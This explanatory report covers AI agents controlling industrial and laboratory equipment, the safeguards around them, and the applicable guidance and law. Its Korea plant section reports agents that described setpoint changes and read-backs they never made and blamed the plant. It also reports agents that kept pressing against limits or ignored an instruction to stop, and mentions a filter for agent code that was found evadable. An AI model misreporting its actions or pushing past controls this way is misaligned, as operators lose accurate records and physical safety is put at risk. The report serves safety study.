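Five mechanisms in the control software, outside the agent, enforce the boundary. A licence setting determines whether the server for agents starts at all. Each agent presents a key that has a tier, and site-wide ceilings can lower the tier of every key. The software checks each command against the key's tier. Interlocks apply in the part of the software that drives the hardware. Operators' commands go through the same part, so an interlock that blocks a button on the operator's panel also blocks the equivalent command from the agent.

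Four of these mechanisms are security controls, because they determine who may use which tool. Only the interlocks depend on the state of the machine. The agent had a Recipe key, so it could not switch on a power supply directly, but it could write a recipe that did so. After that, the interlocks had to stop anything dangerous.

They did not have to catch a bad product. The time for each layer is its thickness divided by the rate at which the material settles:

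*t* = *d* / *r*

The laboratory's records gave a deposition rate of 0.0403 nanometres a second for carbon, so a layer of 5.38 nanometres should have taken about 133 seconds. The recipe passed the software's validation without a warning, but carbon was now depositing about 30 percent faster than recorded, and the layers came out at about 7 nanometres. The first two mirrors had periods (the thickness of one pair of layers) about 20 percent too large.

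The team gave the agent the measured thicknesses. The agent calculated new rates and assumed that each layer lost about six seconds at the start:

*d* = *r* · (*t* − 6.07)

The agent cut the carbon time to 103.55 seconds and lengthened the ruthenium time. The next mirror had a period error of 2.26 percent. After another correction the error was 0.79 percent, well within the 3 percent limit the team had set before any mirror was made. The team had planned to compare the agent with a human-written recipe but never ran it, so the four scored mirrors do not show whether a person would have done better.

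Other mistakes also fell outside what the safeguards could check.

| Event | Access key | Validation and interlocks | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe used an outdated rate for carbon | Allowed | Allowed | X-ray measurement of the mirror |
| Full recipe ran with no glass in the holder | Allowed | Allowed | Same-day inspection |
| Configuration swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves | No check of labels | No check of labels | Lead author's review before the first real run |

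A spoiled mirror wastes some machine time, but the result could be worse if the tank's agent worked from an outdated heating rate or a mislabelled valve, and its commands could look just as valid. Penkov and colleagues dealt with this by judging the product separately. People entered every measurement used for scoring, and the agent's account could not change the laboratory's earlier records.

Some of the laboratory's process rules were written instructions that the operator applied, not interlocks. They included limits on how fast the power may rise and a requirement for human approval before anyone uses a new pair of materials.

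A switch can block an agent's actions even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. In one episode, the control software rejected three of the agent's uploads because the operator's side was in local mode, which blocks remote commands. The agent had instructions to stop in this situation, but it kept checking whether remote mode had returned. Local mode still kept it from uploading anything.

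### A slow abort and an untested boundary

The tools that change something on the sputtering machine return as soon as the control software accepts the request, so a successful reply doesn't show that the machine carried it out. The same was true in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory. In one case, the software accepted a command to a power supply and discarded it without logging it, so the caller treated the supply as on while it was off. Treating a supply as off when it is on would be more dangerous. Penkov and colleagues recommend following every command with a second call that reads the machine's actual state.

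The abort command has the same weakness. It starts a shutdown that took about 30 seconds, and an open message box can delay it until an operator closes the box. If a light curtain relied on this abort, the formula in ISO 13855 would put it 48 metres from the danger, since a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers that distance in 30 seconds. The command is suitable for ending a process but not for protecting someone within reach of the machine.

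Pausing did not put the machine in a safe state either. When a recipe paused on a fault, the machine did not close any valves or stop any gas, because its configuration did not define what a pause should do. This happened in five runs in a row, and each time the agent retried without involving a person and the run continued. Retrying saved time here, but on a machine that uses a flammable gas, the designers would need to decide what a pause does before letting an agent respond to it.

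Penkov and colleagues say that no one has deliberately tried to break the safeguards, and they do not claim that the five mechanisms would resist a determined attempt. They note that another team did attack its own filter for agent-written code on a trapped-ion experiment, using 1,932 scripts, and found that one stage could be evaded. The sputtering results are therefore evidence about an agent making honest mistakes. They do not show how the boundary would hold against prompt injection or an attacker with a stolen key. Penkov and colleagues also disclose 16 defects found during the work and the lead author's ownership of the company that sells the control software.

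### Agents in industrial process control

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change setpoints on an air-drying plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber. It is a research installation, but its dryer, air handler and chiller are commercial machines run by a programmable logic controller (PLC), and several research groups use it daily.

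Every command passed through the same safety program, which checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint in that run, whether the value was within range and whether a person had recently made a change. The program also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. If a command passed, the program wrote the value, read it back and logged it.

Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use or what its limits were. The agents had to raise the humidity of the air leaving the chamber in eight runs and warm the chamber by 0.6 °C in six. They reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

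The safety program refused 25 of the 61 commands it received.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed in that run | 15 |
| Total change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

The 41 percent refusal rate overstates how often the agents were about to do something dangerous. They could learn the rules only by breaking them, and 11 of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's own notes, should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature. The refusals are better evidence that an agent will try any control it associates with its goal. In one run, an agent that had reached the limit on total change kept requesting further changes until the program had refused five commands in a row and the run ended.

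The agents' reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, and it claimed to have read back the values for four of them. When it noticed that the setpoint had not changed, it blamed the plant. Between 24 and 68 percent of the factual claims in a run by GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, lacked support in what it had been shown. For OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, the range was 4 to 19 percent. An operator should therefore rely on the PLC's readings and the command log rather than the agent's account.

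These tests covered one plant, one setpoint at a time and mild changes. Earlier work was on a much smaller scale. The laboratory rig that Vyas and Mercangöz used in 2025 had two heaters limited to 0.3 watts each, so the tank's heater is more than 160,000 times as powerful as either. On the real rig, their models took 34 seconds on average to decide, and sometimes more than a minute, while the heaters kept running on the previous command. In one example, a model's 30-second temperature forecast was 3.3 degrees too high. Those models are now old, but the delay matters for any agent that controls a process directly.

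An agent can also reduce how often a safety system has to act. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) tested models on upsets in a chemical process. Under a reduced version of conventional control, the reactor's pressure reached the interlock at 3,000 kilopascals in 15 of 39 episodes. When Anthropic's Sonnet-5 supervised the process, the process stayed within every hard limit in all 39. In one difficult episode, the model switched on extra control of the feed's composition, cut production and adjusted the reactor's level.

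The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage. In the 15 difficult episodes, a fuller conventional control scheme kept the average peak pressure at 2,797 kilopascals, almost the same as the model's 2,774, and the model achieved its figure by feeding in about 19 percent less fresh material. With zero trips in 39 upsets, the true trip rate could still be as high as 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the result is evidence against assuming that an agent always places more demands on the safety system than the control it replaces.

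### What the joint guidance recommends

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 warns against using language models for safety decisions and states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions.

Under the guidance, a person should be able to step in at certain points when an AI system does change control logic. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the machine's state could trigger human intervention. For the tank, the agent might be allowed to move the setpoint between 75 and 85 °C but need approval to set it higher, or to change it at all when the two thermometers disagree.

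Human approval doesn't have to slow a process like the one in Korea. The 14 runs produced 61 commands for the safety program, about four per run, and most runs lasted long enough for a person to review each command. Approval would work badly for a robot arm that needs a new command several times a second, so there the filter or speed limit has to work without an approver. Even on a slow process, the approver needs to see the actual readings, because an agent's summary may describe changes that never happened.

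CISA and its partners ask operators to set thresholds for switching from AI control to ordinary automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's performance or safety falls below a certain level. Operators should also add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety and emergency procedures. Before doing any of this, they should consider whether an established technology would do the job, as an ordinary PID controller would if the task were only to hold the tank at 80 °C.

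The guidance leaves much of the detail to the operator, and the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues fills in some of it for plants that use a language model to recover from faults. The operator should record the exact model version with every decision, because a supplier may change a model without notice. Before each update, engineers should replay a set of recorded faults and accept the new model only if the external check approves its actions.

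### How long people can run a plant by hand

Falling back to manual control works only if enough people can still operate the plant. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. An industry coalition's report cites the survey, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026).

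More organisations have a plan for reduced or manual operation than can sustain it. A 2023 SANS Institute survey found that 56 percent had documented and practised such a plan for cyber incidents. The 56 and 15 percent figures come from different questions, and a plant that can run at half capacity for a week would count in the 56 percent but perhaps not in the 15 percent.

Recovering from an incident may take more than two days. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports another SANS survey, of 330 professionals. Among those whose organisations had suffered an incident in the past year, about 56 percent said that fixing it took two days or longer after containment, and 19 percent said it took more than a month. Only a third tested or simulated the recovery of their industrial systems, and 16 percent said they never formally tested their recovery plans.

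These figures probably make the fallback from an AI agent look worse than it is. They concern cyber incidents, which can disable the controllers, and only 40 percent of the incidents disrupted operations. If the tank's agent fails, the PLC, the thermometer and the heater loop still work. The operator can disconnect the agent and leave the PLC to hold the tank at 80 °C for as long as necessary. Falling back to ordinary automation is therefore much more practical than falling back to people turning valves, provided the owner has kept that automation working.

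An owner can lose this advantage gradually. If the agent takes over batch planning, nobody may update the old program when the recipes change. The joint guidance warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need during a failure. It recommends training them to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Regular shifts without the agent would test both the program and the staff. If the owner has cut operators because the agent does their work, these shifts would also show whether enough remain.

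An attack that also disables the controllers is harder to handle, and the survey figures apply directly to it. A small town with stored water, like Braham, can manage by hand for a while, but a chemical plant with hundreds of control loops may have no manual mode beyond shutting down safely. In that case, the plant relies on its safety instrumented system and stays off until engineers have restored its controllers.

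### Binding law and voluntary standards

CISA and its partners state that their guidance imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary. Binding rules for machinery come from elsewhere.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is binding and will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. From then, manufacturers must design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A machine with self-evolving behaviour or some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

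The strictest procedure applies to safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The manufacturer cannot certify such a component alone and must have an independent body assess it. An agent that only chooses setpoints, with a conventional trip protecting the machine, would probably not fall into this category, but the manufacturer would still have to cover the agent's behaviour in the general risk assessment.

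The regulation can also affect an owner who adds an agent to an existing machine. A change made by digital means can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or a higher risk that requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. In the United States, OSHA's rules for mechanical power presses are binding too. They apply to the press itself, whether a person or an agent starts the stroke.

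ISO 10218:2025, the robot safety standard that now contains the limits on contact with people, restricts a robot's motion whatever program commands it. Like other international standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a standard officially listed under a law can presume that its product meets the legal requirements which that standard covers. Manufacturers may prove safety in another way, but this presumption gives them a strong reason to follow listed standards.

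Standards for AI in safety functions are less mature. In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI systems. It provides information rather than requirements, and it distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that affects one only indirectly. The tank's agent is in the second group because it can change how often the trip has to act. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 and above.

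In December 2025, CISA and its partners found that international AI standards were still written mainly for ordinary IT, and warned that AI systems may not meet the safety certification that operational technology (OT) requires. The three European standards documents they cited concern the security of AI. An owner who wanted to replace the tank's trip with a language model would have had few standards to certify it against.

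| Document | Legal status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding in the EU from 20 January 2027 | Independent assessment of self-evolving machine learning in safety functions |
| OSHA press rules | Binding in the United States | Controls and guards on the press itself |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Limits on robot motion and contact |
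| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative only | None |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Voluntary | No safety decisions by language models, human intervention points and a fallback |

There is little evidence on whether binding rules reduce physical harm in operational technology (OT). Christopher reports that sites under mandatory cybersecurity rules had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and risks to physical safety. The safety comparison rests on about six cases, since 22 percent of the 330 respondents had an incident and 8 percent of those incidents put physical safety or reliability at risk. Regulated sites may also differ in other ways, such as having larger budgets and more staff.
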